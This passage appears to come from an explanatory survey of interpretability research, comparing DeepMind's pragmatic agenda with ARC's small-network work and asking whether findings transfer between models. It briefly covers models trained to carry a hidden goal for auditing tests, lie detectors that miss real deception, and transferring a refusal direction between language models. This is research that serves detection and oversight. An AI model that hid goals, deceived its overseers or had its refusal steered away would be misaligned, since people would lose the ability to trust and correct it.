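The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced its decision. It spent much of 2024 on designs that reconstructed activations better, and says this taught it little about whether autoencoders were useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as one of its prediction that classifiers built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not. It still considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

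The DeepMind researchers are wary of toy models because they think it is too easy to study quirks that will not generalise. They accept that some toy projects could be excellent but hold them to a higher standard. They also say superposition has remained relevant for years and across architectures. Much of what researchers know about it comes from toy models.

#### What the two sides disagree about

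ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who could fully explain a language model should be able to explain these networks. ARC concludes that explaining a network with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can explain a model with billions of parameters.

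This is a good argument about how to reach a complete explanation, but the DeepMind team doubts that safety requires one. The team thinks networks contain some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour and a long tail of messy heuristics, and it is willing to ignore the tail or limit its effects. The 432-parameter network seems to fit this description, since five of its neurons are fairly clear and eleven are obscure.

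How much the unexplained tail matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. A partial explanation can be enough to find out why a model behaves oddly in a test. But if a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably miss it, and the cause could lie in the tail. ARC hopes that mechanistic estimates will eventually reveal such rare failures. Bounding the tail's effects is also difficult, as Gross and colleagues found when they tried to do this for small errors in a one-layer network.

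Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to tackle this with renormalisation, methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details they can ignore when describing a system on a larger scale. So far this is only a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues want to repeat the path that led from a theory of features, through experiments on toy models, to sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team draws a much less encouraging lesson from the same history.

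#### Replies and objections

One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. The commenter said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. The team had already responded to a similar objection in the post. It grants that the point might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy such work most. It recommends setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then checking whether the work has made progress. Another commenter defended the pragmatic approach, arguing that most progress comes from small improvements.

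*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability methods only by results on practical tasks, those methods have to compete with others that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. Projects would then survive by scoring well, whether or not they produce any understanding. The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a practical task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others had to discover it. The team also accepts that people can optimise too hard for a task. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well in tests but miss real deception.

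Three months before the DeepMind announcement, Nanda and 28 other researchers from many organisations published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in a journal. The paper's view of small networks lies between the two sides, as it compares them to fruit flies but also gives the warning described in the first section.

### When a finding carries over to another model

Whether small networks can serve the purpose that fruit flies serve in biology depends on how far a finding about one network applies to others. Training the same network again does not always produce the same mechanism. All 151 of Gross and colleagues' networks found the largest number in the same way, but the modular addition networks learned several different methods. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent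 networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks, and reported that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Components of two models may:

- perform the same function
- develop at the same point in training
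- occupy similar positions, such as the middle layers
- connect to other components in the same way
- correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, which supply induction heads with information. He used four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine different random starts. In nearly all of the resulting models, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing, even between versions of the same model. A researcher who found such a head in one model could therefore predict roughly when one would form in another, but not where. The models all had the same training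 data, and Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

#### Rotated features

Two models may also represent the same features in different directions. In the first section's two-neuron example, "plural" had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "French" had (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose a second network is identical except that its activation space is rotated 90° anticlockwise. "Plural" now has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), so anyone who reads the second network using the first network's directions will mistake plural nouns for French text.

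McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained transformers differ in almost exactly this way. He studied a two-layer ReLU transformer that tracks nested brackets and nine versions of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another's activations worse than guessing their average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the other model as on its own.

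He also reports that the decoder directions of autoencoders from different versions of Pythia-70M matched closely, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rotations are random, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave the best matches at around 0.2 unless he had already corrected for the rotation. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

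#### Carrying a direction between language models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted linear maps between the activations of 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used these maps to transfer directions found in one model to another, including a direction that makes a model refuse requests. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the transferred refusal direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. Adding 32 prompts of the kind used to find the direction raised this to 102%, while fitting the map only on maths word problems gave 2%. Random directions had almost no effect.

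The prompts used to fit a map can affect how well it works. Another direction scores whether an answer is correct. On a set of science questions, a map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the improvement that the second model's own direction gave, even though 600 of the questions used to fit it came from that set. The direction is applied to a question together with a proposed answer, but the map had been fitted on questions alone. Adding unlabelled questions with their possible answers to the fitting data raised the figure to 88%.

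These results show that some findings can carry over between quite different language models, if the map covers the right kind of input. But the results concern single directions, which are much simpler than circuits, and all 11 models were trained on large amounts of text. A network trained only to find the second-largest number has no activations for most of the prompts such a map would need.
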